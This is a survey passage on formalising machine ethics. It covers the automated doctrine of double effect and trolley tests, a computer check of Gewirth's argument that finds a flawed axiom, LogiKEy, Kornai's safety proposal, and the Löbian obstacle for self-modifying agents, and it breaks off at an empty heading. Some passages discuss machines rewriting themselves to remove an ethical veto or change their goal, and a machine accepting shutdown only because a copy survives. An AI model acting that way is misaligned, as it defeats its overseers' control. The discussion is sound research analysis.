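The survey vehicle has no rule for judging an action that does both good and harm. Philosophers have long used the *doctrine of double effect* for such cases. It permits some harms as side effects of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker if the defender intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

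In a standard example, one bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die, while another kills the same number of civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The doctrine of double effect may permit the first attack if the military gain is large enough, but it forbids the second. A system that applies the doctrine to itself therefore has to reason about its own intentions as well as the outcomes.

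### A language for intentions and obligations

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a logic called the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, where "deontic" means "concerned with obligation". Its core is the event calculus, a relative of the situation calculus that describes which events start and stop which conditions, and when. To this it adds modal operators, including:

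| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| B(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a believes φ |
| K(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a knows φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a desires φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | At time t, agent a intends φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | At time t, if φ holds, agent a ought to bring about χ |

The operators can be nested, so K(a, t, I(a, t, φ)) means that the agent knows it intends φ. Under one rule of inference, an agent intends χ if it ought to bring about χ in a certain situation, believes that it ought to, and believes that it is in that situation.

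Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use operators because ordinary predicates lead to contradictions. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, one could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the agent does know that Moe is the killer.

Their theorem prover, ShadowProver, blocks this step by temporarily replacing each formula that starts with a modal operator with a single letter, so that an ordinary first-order prover cannot substitute anything inside it (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019, *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*). If the first-order prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for the operators and tries again. In 2019 its designers had not yet proved that this method derives everything the rules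 allow and nothing else.

The operators get their meaning from such rules rather than from possible worlds. An agent knows and believes whatever follows from what it knows and believes, but no rule makes it intend whatever follows from what it intends. The calculus therefore avoids the side-effect problem that Khaitovich and Özgün set out to solve.

### The doctrine, clause by clause

Let Γ be everything the system has to reason from, σ the situation, and α the action that agent a is considering at time t. A function μ gives each condition a value at each moment up to a horizon H. An effect is good if it starts a condition with positive value or ends one with negative value, and bad in the opposite cases. "Γ ⊢ φ" means that φ is provable from Γ, and "Γ ⊬ φ" that it is not. In slightly simplified notation, the clauses are:

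- **F1:** Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, ¬α). The system cannot prove that it ought not to do α. (The published formula has one negation too many for its stated meaning, "not forbidden".)
- **F2:** Σ (value of conditions started − value of conditions ended) > γ, summed over every moment from t + 1 to H. The good outweighs the bad by more than a threshold γ.
- **F3a:** Γ ⊢ I(a, t, g) for at least one good effect g. F2 must still hold when the other good effects are left out, so a lucky bonus cannot justify the harm.
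- **F3b:** Γ ⊬ I(a, t, b) for every bad effect b. The system cannot prove that it intends any of the harm.
- **F4:** Γ ⊢ ¬(b ▷ g) for every bad effect b and good effect g. No harm is a means to any of the good.

The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". To test whether b is a means to g, the system deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in b and checks whether g still comes about. If g does not, b is a means to g. For example, throwing a stone is a means to breaking a window, because without the stone the window stays whole.

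An agent satisfies F3b if nothing in Γ implies that it intends the harm, so an agent may pass only because the record of its intentions is incomplete. First-order logic is also undecidable, so no program can always establish that a formula has no proof. In practice, the prover has to stop searching at some point and treat its failure to find a proof as if no proof exists.

### The switch and the push

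Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the clauses on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people, P1 and P2, who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill P3. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing P3 in front of it, which will kill him.

The designers gave the system the obligation to save P1 and P2, and from this it derived the intention to save them. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5. Once the trolley has passed, either action leaves one person dead instead of two, an improvement of 1 at each moment. The clauses then come out as follows:

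| Clause | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| F1: not forbidden | Passes | Passes |
| F2: enough net good | Passes | Passes |
| F3a: intends a good effect | Passes | Passes |
| F3b: intends no bad effect | Passes | Passes |
| F4: harm is not a means | Passes | Fails |

The two cases differ only on F4. If one deletes P3, the switch in the first scene still sends the trolley away from the other two people, but in the second scene nothing stops the trolley and they die.

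The two scenarios contain 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating each scenario with and without the action took 0.6 to 1.1 seconds per run. Checking F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, and checking F4 took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the push. The whole test took about four seconds, but the scenarios were tiny and every fact in them was certain. In *Strength Factors* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord began to add uncertainty by giving beliefs five grades, from "acceptable" to "certain", with each conclusion only as strong as its weakest premise.

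These two cases do not show that a system needs to represent intentions, because the intention clauses had the same result in both. According to the survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), Berreby and colleagues implemented double effect with rules against actions that are bad in themselves, that produce good through a bad effect, or that are bad overall. Those rules do not mention intention, but they should also allow the switch and forbid the push.

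Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a case in which intention does matter, though they did not simulate it. Two self-driving cars have the same utilities and available actions, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them whenever it can. Each car must hit either a human or a dog. Hitting the dog satisfies the doctrine for the first car, but for the second it fails condition F3b.

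This example also raises a difficulty for the doctrine, because one would presumably still want the second car to hit the dog and spare the human, which the doctrine does not permit. A defender could answer that the verdict is more useful for evaluating the car than for guiding its actions, since an inspector who learned of the second car's intention would have good reason to keep it off the road.

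### What the system must know about itself

The informal version of the doctrine has a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to do harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised this clause later in 2017, in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*. The agent must desire to be in a different situation, one that offers a harmless action that is not forbidden, and must believe that it would not do α there. The system proved the first part in 0.78 seconds and the second in 8.4 seconds. It derived both from descriptions of the situations and general principles about what agents do and ought to do, so the proof is not evidence of any reluctance specific to that agent.

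Another extension permits self-sacrifice. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses harm to himself as a means of saving others, which F4 would forbid. The extended doctrine makes an exception if the agent knows that the harm is confined to itself. This requires first-person knowledge, because a robot may know that the robot in bay 3 will be crushed without knowing that it is that robot.

In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues demonstrated first-person reasoning with three small humanoid robots. They adapted a puzzle by the philosopher Luciano Floridi in which some robots receive a "dumbing pill" that makes them unable to speak and the others receive a placebo. Instead of giving the robots pills, the experimenters tapped sensors on their heads and muted two of the robots. They then asked the robots which pill each had received.

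1. Each robot tried to prove that it had not received a dumbing pill, and failed.
2. Each therefore tried to say "I don't know", but only the third made a sound.
3. The third robot heard itself and recorded that it had spoken.
4. It already knew that a robot cannot speak after taking a dumbing pill. It inferred that it had not taken one, and announced that it could now prove this.

The experiment shows that a program can use the calculus to draw a conclusion about itself from something it has just done. The important step is that the third robot recorded the speaker as "I", since anyone else who heard it could have made the same inference about it. In a simulated version of the test, the program supplied that record directly instead of having a robot recognise its own voice. Bringsjord does not believe the robots are conscious, and the paper claims only to reproduce part of the logical structure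 of self-consciousness.

The puzzle also does not involve the robots' goals, though an earlier simulation from the same laboratory came closer to doing so. A robot called Cogito saw a red splotch on the head of a robot that copied its movements, and inferred that it was looking at its own reflection. It did not want a splotch, so it formed the intention to wipe its forehead.

### Setting desires against values

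Double effect tests a single action, but an agent often has to choose among several permissible plans. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) represents the agent's values and desires as formulas of temporal logic. It ranks the values in levels and inserts the desires at a level set by a number, the agent's *degree of morality*. At degree 1 the desires come first, and at the highest degree they come after all the values. To compare two plans, the agent starts at the top and finds the first level at which they satisfy different formulas. A plan is better if it satisfies every formula at that level that the other does, and at least one more.

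In their example, a robot is delivering blood in a hospital and someone is standing in its way. It can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Far from the theatre, the plans satisfy these formulas:

| Formula | Type | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬dangerous | First value | Yes | Yes |
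| G ¬annoyed | Second value | Yes | No |
| F destination | Desire | Yes | Yes |
| F (destination ∧ ¬delayed) | Desire | No | Yes |

At degree 3, the robot considers the first value, then the second value, then the desires. The plans tie on the first value, and asking is less annoying, so the robot asks. At degree 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to an operation in progress, the desires come before the second value. The horn satisfies both desires and asking satisfies only one, so the robot sounds the horn. Near the theatre it would ask even at degree 2, because the horn would violate the first value. At degree 1 it would sound the horn there too, so Grandi and colleagues would restrict this robot to degrees 2 and 3.

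A single level always decides the choice between two plans, so the explanation is short. But the language has no formula about the degree of morality, so someone else has to set it, and the robot cannot reason about whether this delivery is urgent enough to lower it.

The method also does not account for intentions or means. If the agent's values were only that each of the three people should survive, the switch and the push would satisfy the same formulas and tie. The designer could add the value "never push anyone", but would then be deciding the case directly. Another approach combines planning with double effect. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on work by Lindner and colleagues, whose program checks whole plans against several ethical principles, including double effect. The program can also explain a verdict, for instance by reporting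 that a plan is impermissible because it involves lying.

Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two given plans is fast. Finding out whether any plan satisfies all the values is as hard as classical planning, for which no fast general method is known. Their model assumes a single agent in a known environment, where actions always have the expected results. It also does poorly with values that are a matter of degree.

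### Descriptions and numbers

Someone who pushes P3 could argue that they intended only to stop the trolley with a heavy body, and that the death was a side effect. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, because the harm is so close to the means that it is hard to say whether the agent intended it. The formal definition of a means gives a clear answer. It tests whether the rescue depends on P3 by deleting him from the scene altogether, regardless of whether the rescue depends on his death. This resembles a proposal by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who wanted the doctrine to count against harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plans.

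The definition can go wrong when an action both harms and helps the same person. Suppose a rescuer breaks a patient's rib while restarting her heart. The broken rib does nothing to save her, but deleting everything that mentions the patient also deletes the grounds for concluding that she survives. The system may therefore classify the injury as a means and forbid the rescue. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is "far from perfect" and gives unintuitive results when two events share an object.

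People's descriptions may also depend on the moral judgements that the doctrine is meant to support. In Knobe's experiments, people were more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapproved of the result. Suppose a man diverts a trolley towards a worker to save a rare wildflower. Some people would say he intended the worker's death, but would not say this of a man who diverted the trolley to save five people. A program with a fixed definition of "means" treats both deaths as side effects, and it can reject the first action under F2 because saving a flower does not justify a death. But the designer's judgements may still affect which intentions and effects go into Γ.

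The philosophical paper *What have I done?* argues that what someone intentionally does depends on our shared understanding of what counts as doing it. If so, a designer would have to encode that understanding case by case. The problem remains if one formalises a different ethical theory. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) formalises Kant's test of whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle, and critics have long objected that the test's result depends on how one states the principle.

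The verdict also depends on numbers the designer chooses. F2 adds up the improvement at every moment up to the horizon, so changing the horizon or the threshold can change whether the same rescue passes. One can reply that the formalisation at least makes these choices visible, and that people who disagree about a verdict can find the number or premise responsible.

### Whether the recorded intention is the real one

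In the trolley tests, the system intends to save two people because its designers gave it that obligation. In the counterfactuals paper's calculus, the agent also *knows* any intention it derives from an obligation, and the rules assume that agents always carry out their intentions. The calculus therefore cannot represent an agent whose behaviour has a cause other than its recorded intention.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require access to a system's actual intentions and prohibitions before they will certify it. They say that a complete black box cannot be verified, because asking it what it intends means relying on its honesty. An ordinary planning program meets the requirement more easily because it searches for a plan that achieves the goal it was given, so the recorded goal directs its behaviour.

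The requirement is harder to meet when the intentions belong to a person. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose an AI system that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. They argue that killing is prohibited because the victim loses all future goals, an idea related to arguments that derive moral rights from agency. In two simulations, ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the system must lock an attacker's gun, and three seconds to prove that it must let the police shoot him. But the proofs rely on premises about what each person intends, which a real system would have to infer from what it observes.

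A designer can also infer intentions from behaviour. The method in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) measures how much an agent's choices could change its chance of reaching a given state, and where its actual behaviour falls within that range. The agent's "intention quotient" is high if it makes the state about as likely as it can. This method would not distinguish the two cars when each must hit either a human or a dog, because they do the same thing. An inspector would have to watch them on roads where they could easily avoid the dog.

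Language models can give the usual verdicts without a formal proof. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven of the eight endorsed pulling the lever and one declined to choose. GPT-5 approved pulling the lever because it minimised harm, and rejected the push as "direct intentional killing". Such answers are not very stable, since *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) found that asking models to reason explicitly often made them more decisive but increased their disagreements. The answers are also judgements about a person in a story, so they do not establish what the model itself would intend if it controlled the switch.

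## From having purposes to respecting others: Gewirth's argument checked by computer

The double-effect system can rule out an action only because its designers specified which outcomes are bad and what it ought to do. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that a rational agent can work out a basic moral principle for itself. He held that an agent that thinks through what acting for a purpose involves must claim rights to freedom and well-being and grant the same rights to all other agents. The resulting rule, which he called the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, is to respect the freedom and well-being of those your actions affect as well as your own. If he was right, a machine that reasons about its own goals could derive a moral principle without being given one.

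### The argument in six steps

Gewirth put the argument in the first person because each step is a judgement the agent makes from its own standpoint. The version below is slightly condensed from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*.

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose, E.
2. E is good, in the sense that I think it worth achieving. (A burglar thinks this about stealing.)
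3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me, and I must have them.
5. Other people should therefore not interfere with them, so I have a right to them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so every agent has the right.

"Freedom" here means controlling one's behaviour by one's own unforced choice. "Well-being" covers life, health and the other general conditions for acting successfully.

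In the first four steps, the agent reasons about its own purposes. Steps 1 and 2 concern a single purpose, but step 3 generalises over every purpose the agent has or might have, so a system needs a variable that stands for purposes. In step 6, the agent examines its reason for claiming the right. Gewirth concludes only that every rational agent must accept that all agents have these rights, because he wanted to avoid deriving an "ought" directly from facts about what agents need.

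### A logic of obligation inside higher-order logic

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, checked the argument with Isabelle/HOL, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that verifies every step of a proof and can use automated provers to fill gaps. Isabelle/HOL works in higher-order logic, where "higher-order" refers to the logic's richer grammar, not to reasoning about one's goals. This logic has no built-in symbols for obligation or for "I", so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added them by *embedding*, which means defining the symbols of one logic in the language of another.

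Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, explain the technique using necessity. They treat a sentence φ as a function that takes a possible world and returns true or false. "Necessarily φ" is then

□φ = λw. ∀v (R w v → φ v).

λw marks a function of w, and R w v means that world v is possible relative to w. This is the usual possible-worlds definition written in ordinary higher-order logic, so existing provers can reason about necessity.

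*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes how Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did the same for a logic of obligation by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. In this logic, O⟨φ | σ⟩ means that φ ought to hold given σ.

To handle "I", Fuenmayor and Benzmüller followed the philosopher David Kaplan in making the truth of a sentence depend on a *context* as well as a world. Each context c has an agent, whose standpoint it represents, and a world. "I act for a purpose" is true in c if the agent of c acts for a purpose in the world of c. A sentence is *indexically valid* if it is true in every context at that context's own world. The standard example is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. They use indexical validity for the judgements that Gewirth thinks every agent must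 make. Below, □ᴰφ means that φ is indexically valid.

### What the computer verified

Two definitions carry much of the argument:

PPA(a) = ∃E ActsOnPurpose(a, E)

RightTo(a, φ) = Oᵢ(∀b ¬InterferesWith(b, φ(a))).

PPA stands for "prospective purposive agent", Gewirth's term for a being with purposes. By the second definition, a has a right to a property φ if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with a's having it. (Oᵢ is the logic's operator for what ideally ought to be.) With FWB for freedom and well-being, the theorem is that

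∀x (PPA(x) → RightTo(x, FWB))

is indexically valid. Isabelle verifies the proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. A companion program, Nitpick, found a small model in which all the axioms are true, which shows that they are consistent. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection whose maintainers keep testing its entries against the current version of Isabelle, published the first version in October 2018. That version proved only that each agent must claim the right for itself. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the stronger theorem above, by which each agent must also grant the right to the others.

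Gewirth's stated premises were not enough for the proof. According to the comments in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several more:

- **Agency is essential.** Anyone who is an agent is one from every standpoint. If X regards itself as an agent, Y must regard X as one too.
- **Good things ought to be.** ◇φ → O⟨φ | □ᴰGood(a, φ)⟩. If φ is possible, then it ought to hold, given that it is good for a from every standpoint.
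- **Freedom and well-being are contingent.** Anyone could have them, and anyone could lack them.
- **Ought implies ought to be possible.** If φ ought to hold, then it ought to be possible for φ to hold.
- **Interference.** Someone interferes with φ if and only if φ is not possible.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed as minor, but some of these additions are questionable. For example, the last axiom implies that if an avalanche traps a climber with no chance of getting free, some individual is interfering with him.

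The second addition causes a more serious problem. Isabelle checks that each line follows from earlier ones, but not that a proof uses its premises in the way its author intended. After the script derives that the agent's purpose is good, it never uses that fact again, nor the assumption that the agent acts for a purpose. It gets the goodness of freedom and well-being from the added axiom instead:

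1. In this logic, φ can be obligatory given σ only if some world makes both true.
2. Here σ is "φ is good for a from every standpoint". By definition, this is true in all worlds or in none.
3. The axiom therefore implies that *anything* possible is good for everyone from every standpoint.
4. Lacking freedom and well-being is possible, so that is good for everyone too.

The rest of the proof then works equally well for lacking freedom and well-being. The published axioms give every individual, with or without purposes, both a right to freedom and well-being and a right to lack them. The axioms remain consistent because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

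This can be repaired by having the axiom say that φ ought to hold *if* it is possible and good for a from every standpoint, so that one must establish the goodness before deriving the obligation. Because agency is essential, someone who acts for a purpose does so from every standpoint, and therefore finds freedom and well-being good from every standpoint. The proof then depends on step 1, and the right to be without freedom no longer follows. Gewirth's argument is therefore valid with the repaired axiom, but the original computer check did not establish that the axioms meant what they were supposed to mean.

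### LogiKEy

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy ("Logic and Knowledge Engineering"), a general method based on this and similar studies. The designer embeds a logic, writes a moral or legal theory in it, and tests the theory on particular cases. If the theory gives the wrong result for a case, the designer can revise the theory or replace the logic.

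One of their cases uses the European Union's data protection law. It assumes that personal data ought to be processed lawfully, that data ought to be erased if someone has processed it unlawfully and kept otherwise, and that someone has processed Peter's data unlawfully. In a standard logic of obligation, their encoding of these statements is contradictory, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The provers therefore derived that the data ought to be erased, that it ought to be kept, and that Mary, another person in the example, ought to be killed. When Benzmüller and his co-authors switched to a logic with conditional obligations, the contradiction disappeared and the provers no longer derived that Mary ought to be killed.

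They want to use such theories in a separate *ethical reasoner* inside an autonomous system. A planner would propose actions, and the ethical reasoner would check each critical one before the system carried it out. In 2019 they left deployment in cars, homes and robots to future work.

Recent applications have mostly been legal. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) reports that automated tools reasoned correctly about its encoding of the Act's article on prohibited AI systems. The project behind that analysis also produced a logic for a right to know, and researchers have used LogiKEy to formalise mental privacy. In the 2026 teaching paper, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto also describe a process in which language models draft a formalisation, provers work out what follows from it, and Nitpick looks for unintended counterexamples.

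Researchers are also checking the logics themselves more closely. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) notes that many embeddings had been shown to be correct only with pen and paper. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) introduced a way for the computer to prove that two styles of embedding agree, starting with a simple modal logic. Such proofs would not catch the problem in the Gewirth formalisation, which lies in the moral theory, not the underlying logic.

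### Kornai's proposal

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using Gewirth's argument to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, meaning machines with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality. Such a machine would act for purposes and reason about them, so the argument would apply to it whatever its goals. Kornai calculated that safety from extinction requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. Physicists know even the best-measured constants to only about 12 digits, so he concluded that no physical lock could be reliable enough and that the guarantee had to be mathematical. He hoped that, if someone could turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof, ethics would bind machines in the same way that mathematics prevents even the most intelligent machine from squaring the circle with ruler and compass.

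This would be an exception to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Kornai thinks an error-free proof would override the thesis for machines that can understand the proof.

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, report that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have now supplied the formal proof. Kornai and his colleagues prefer this approach to training machines to share human values, because such values may fade as a machine develops, but they expect its rationality only to increase. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the merits of their work do not depend on Kornai's claim.

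### Premises a machine could reject

A machine could deny step 1. Kornai suggests that a loose coalition of AGIs might deny that there is any single "I" to have purposes. A simpler machine might be an instrument that carries out its owner's purposes and has none of its own. Defenders can reply that anyone who argues against the premise is acting for the purpose of winning the argument. This reply works well against a human philosopher, but a program can print "I have no purposes" without intending anything by it. Kornai answers that something that does not choose its goals is not an agent, and that its creator is responsible for what it does. This answer protects the argument, but it means the conclusion does not apply to the instrument, and Kornai considers semi-autonomous machines the main danger.

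Step 3 may also fail for machines. Kornai and his co-authors point out that the prohibition of murder may not matter much to beings that can be copied and restarted. A machine with backups might accept being switched off, as long as some copy could finish its task. A defender of the argument could reply that the machine still needs that copy to be free to act. But if the machine claims only a copy's survival for itself, it may not grant much more to humans, who have no backups.

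The machine must also recognise humans as agents. Kornai asks what would stop an AGI from treating people as people treat earthworms. He suggests building in the ability to recognise agents, or proving that any agent ought to have it, perhaps by erring on the side of caution. He also hopes humans will earn more respect by treating one another better. In the formal proof, the axiom that agency is essential removes the problem, because Y must regard X as an agent whenever X regards itself as one. A real machine would have to work out who is an agent from what it observes, and could get it wrong.

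### From "I need freedom" to "I have a right to it"

Suppose two robots will both stop working unless they recharge, and there is only enough power for one. Each can recognise that the other needs the power without concluding that it ought to leave the power for the other. An agent's need for something does not seem to oblige anyone else, even if the agent needs it for all its purposes.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth replies that an agent who denied having the right would be accepting that others may leave it without freedom and well-being. The agent cannot accept this, because it has already judged that it must have them. But an agent can find a loss unacceptable without thinking that others have a duty to prevent it. The robot, for example, might resolve to fight for the power.

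Defenders add that the right in step 5 is only *prudential*, since the agent claims it to protect its own interests. It becomes moral in step 6, when the agent has to grant the same right to everyone with the same ground for claiming it. This makes step 5 easier to accept but step 6 harder. If "others should leave me the power" means only that this would serve my interests, consistency requires me to admit that leaving the power to the other robot would serve its interests, but I can admit that and still take the power. If the claim in step 5 places a duty on others, consistency does require me to accept the same duty, but then I need a better reason for making the claim.

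The formalisation makes it easier to see where this happens. In the second added axiom, Good(a, φ) specifies whom φ is good for, but the resulting obligation isn't tied to any particular agent and holds from every agent's standpoint. The axiom therefore turns one agent's interest into an obligation that applies to all. Isabelle cannot check whether that is legitimate, because Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assumed the axiom. Kornai quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen's view that Gewirth's thesis "just has to be wrong" and that critics need only find where it fails. Critics who agree with Nielsen would probably point to this axiom.

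### The agent who accepts the proof and is unmoved

A machine that accepts every premise and can prove the theorem could still harm people. Gewirth's theorem is only about what ought to happen, unlike the theorem about squaring the circle, which rules out an outcome and so limits every machine, including those that have no information about it. Carmo and Jones designed their logic so that people can violate an obligation without making the theory inconsistent. In that logic, a machine that proves the theorem and then violates someone's rights has broken an obligation but has not contradicted itself.

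Gewirth's answer was that a rational agent can have no better reason to do something than being logically required to accept that it ought to. This may satisfy someone who asks for a reason, but it does not help with a machine that does not act on its conclusions. Kornai acknowledges that the philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem in 1981: a person willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily". People often act against their own conclusions. Kornai's example is taking a slice of cheesecake while thinking that one shouldn't.

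His main reply is that more rational machines will restrain less rational ones. He hopes for a further theorem, that no system of deduction can be stronger than another unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Machines that respect the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage. He calls these remarks speculative. Even the theorem he hopes for would not be enough, because it would show only that the most capable reasoners can prove the principle. A machine could prove the principle and ignore it, yet reason as well as one that obeyed it.

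By 2023, Kornai and his co-authors were treating the problem as one of design. They call it "Hume's problem", after David Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. In a machine, the passions would be whatever its learned components optimise, and the problem is whether those components or the theorem prover should have the final say. They consider this unsolved and plan to experiment in a closed environment where the machine can only prove theorems.

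A designer could make the machine obey Gewirth's principle by giving the prover a veto over actions, as in LogiKEy's ethical reasoner. This would last as long as the veto worked, but the veto would enforce any other principle just as reliably. Gewirth's argument might still give the designer a reason to choose his principle, but only the veto would restrain the machine.

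## Proving that a successor will keep the goal: tiling agents and Löb's theorem

A machine that can rewrite its own program could remove such a veto. It could also change its goal, or build another machine with a different one. Designers therefore want the machine to approve a *successor* (a later version of itself, or a new agent it builds) only if it can show that the successor will still serve the goal.

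*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that take an action only after proving that it will achieve the goal. The goal is a sentence in the formal theory the agent uses for its proofs, and building a successor counts as an action like any other. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent *tiling* if it will approve successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

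Yudkowsky wants something like proof because tests leave a small risk at every rewrite, and the risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, a machine that rewrites itself a thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of corrupting it. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. Logic also suits this task better than it suits most tasks, because engineers design computer chips to behave predictably.

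### What the agent has to prove

Suppose a household robot has the goal of not waking the baby, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule and writes its proofs in the same theory, T. Let Safe(b) mean that if the successor does b, the baby stays asleep, and let □φ now mean that T proves φ. The robot might reason as follows.

1. The successor does an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. (The robot can confirm this by reading the successor's program.)
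2. So whichever action b the successor does, □Safe(b).
3. For every action b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So whatever the successor does, the baby stays asleep.

The difficulty is in step 3, the claim that whatever T proves about safety is true. The designers presumably believe this, or they would not have given the robot T. But the robot also writes its own proofs in T, so it can use step 3 only if T proves that claim.

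If the robot knew which action the successor would take, it could try to prove that action safe itself, without relying on step 3. But a successor is worth building largely because it will think of things the robot has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle* is that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. The robot therefore has to reason about proofs it has never seen.

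*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a design that needs the same step. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default. An outside observer who trusts T can see that the agent never chooses an action with lower expected utility than the default. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent would have to repeat the observer's argument inside T, including the step that relies on trusting T.

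### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory like T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it already proves. In symbols,

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

This holds for any theory that contains ordinary arithmetic and has axioms that a program could list. Such a theory can encode sentences and proofs as numbers, so it can describe its own proofs.

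Let φ be "playing the trumpet is safe". If T proved the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then by Löb's theorem T would also prove φ, even though the statement seems harmless and one would not expect T to prove φ. Step 3 covers every action, so a theory that proved step 3 would prove every action safe, and the robot's rule would permit every action. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, T would prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default.

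Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof in twelve lines. It uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or □ψ → φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. In outline, the argument is:

1. If T proves ψ, then it also proves the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ.
2. If T proves ψ, it can confirm that it does, so it also proves □ψ.
3. Together these give φ. So if ψ is provable, φ is provable too.
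4. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
5. By the assumption, T also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
6. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also □ψ.
7. From steps 5 and 6, T proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that T can prove its own consistency only if T is inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the resulting difficulty for self-modifying agents the *Löbian obstacle*.

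The same obstacle arises in logics of belief as well as in mathematical proof. The standard logic of belief assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that if it believes something, it believes that it believes it. Rao and Georgeff's introspection axioms make a similar assumption about goals. Ahrenbach shows that the standard logic becomes contradictory once the agent can consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then φ". Montague's result about necessity relies on the same kind of self-reference. Ahrenbach argues that people understand such sentences and that advanced artificial agents will too, so instead of banning them he proposes two weaker logics of knowledge and belief.

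### The button that never gets pressed

A designer might try adding step 3 to T as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, this would make T prove everything. Fallenstein and Soares use an example to show what could go wrong. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each moment, it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

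They call this the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that uses ordinary set theory without the extra axiom avoids the paradox because it cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the agent, and a method for trusting successors must keep that protection. Fallenstein and Soares report that one attempt to avoid the obstacle with probabilities led to almost the same paradox.

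### Theories that trust other theories

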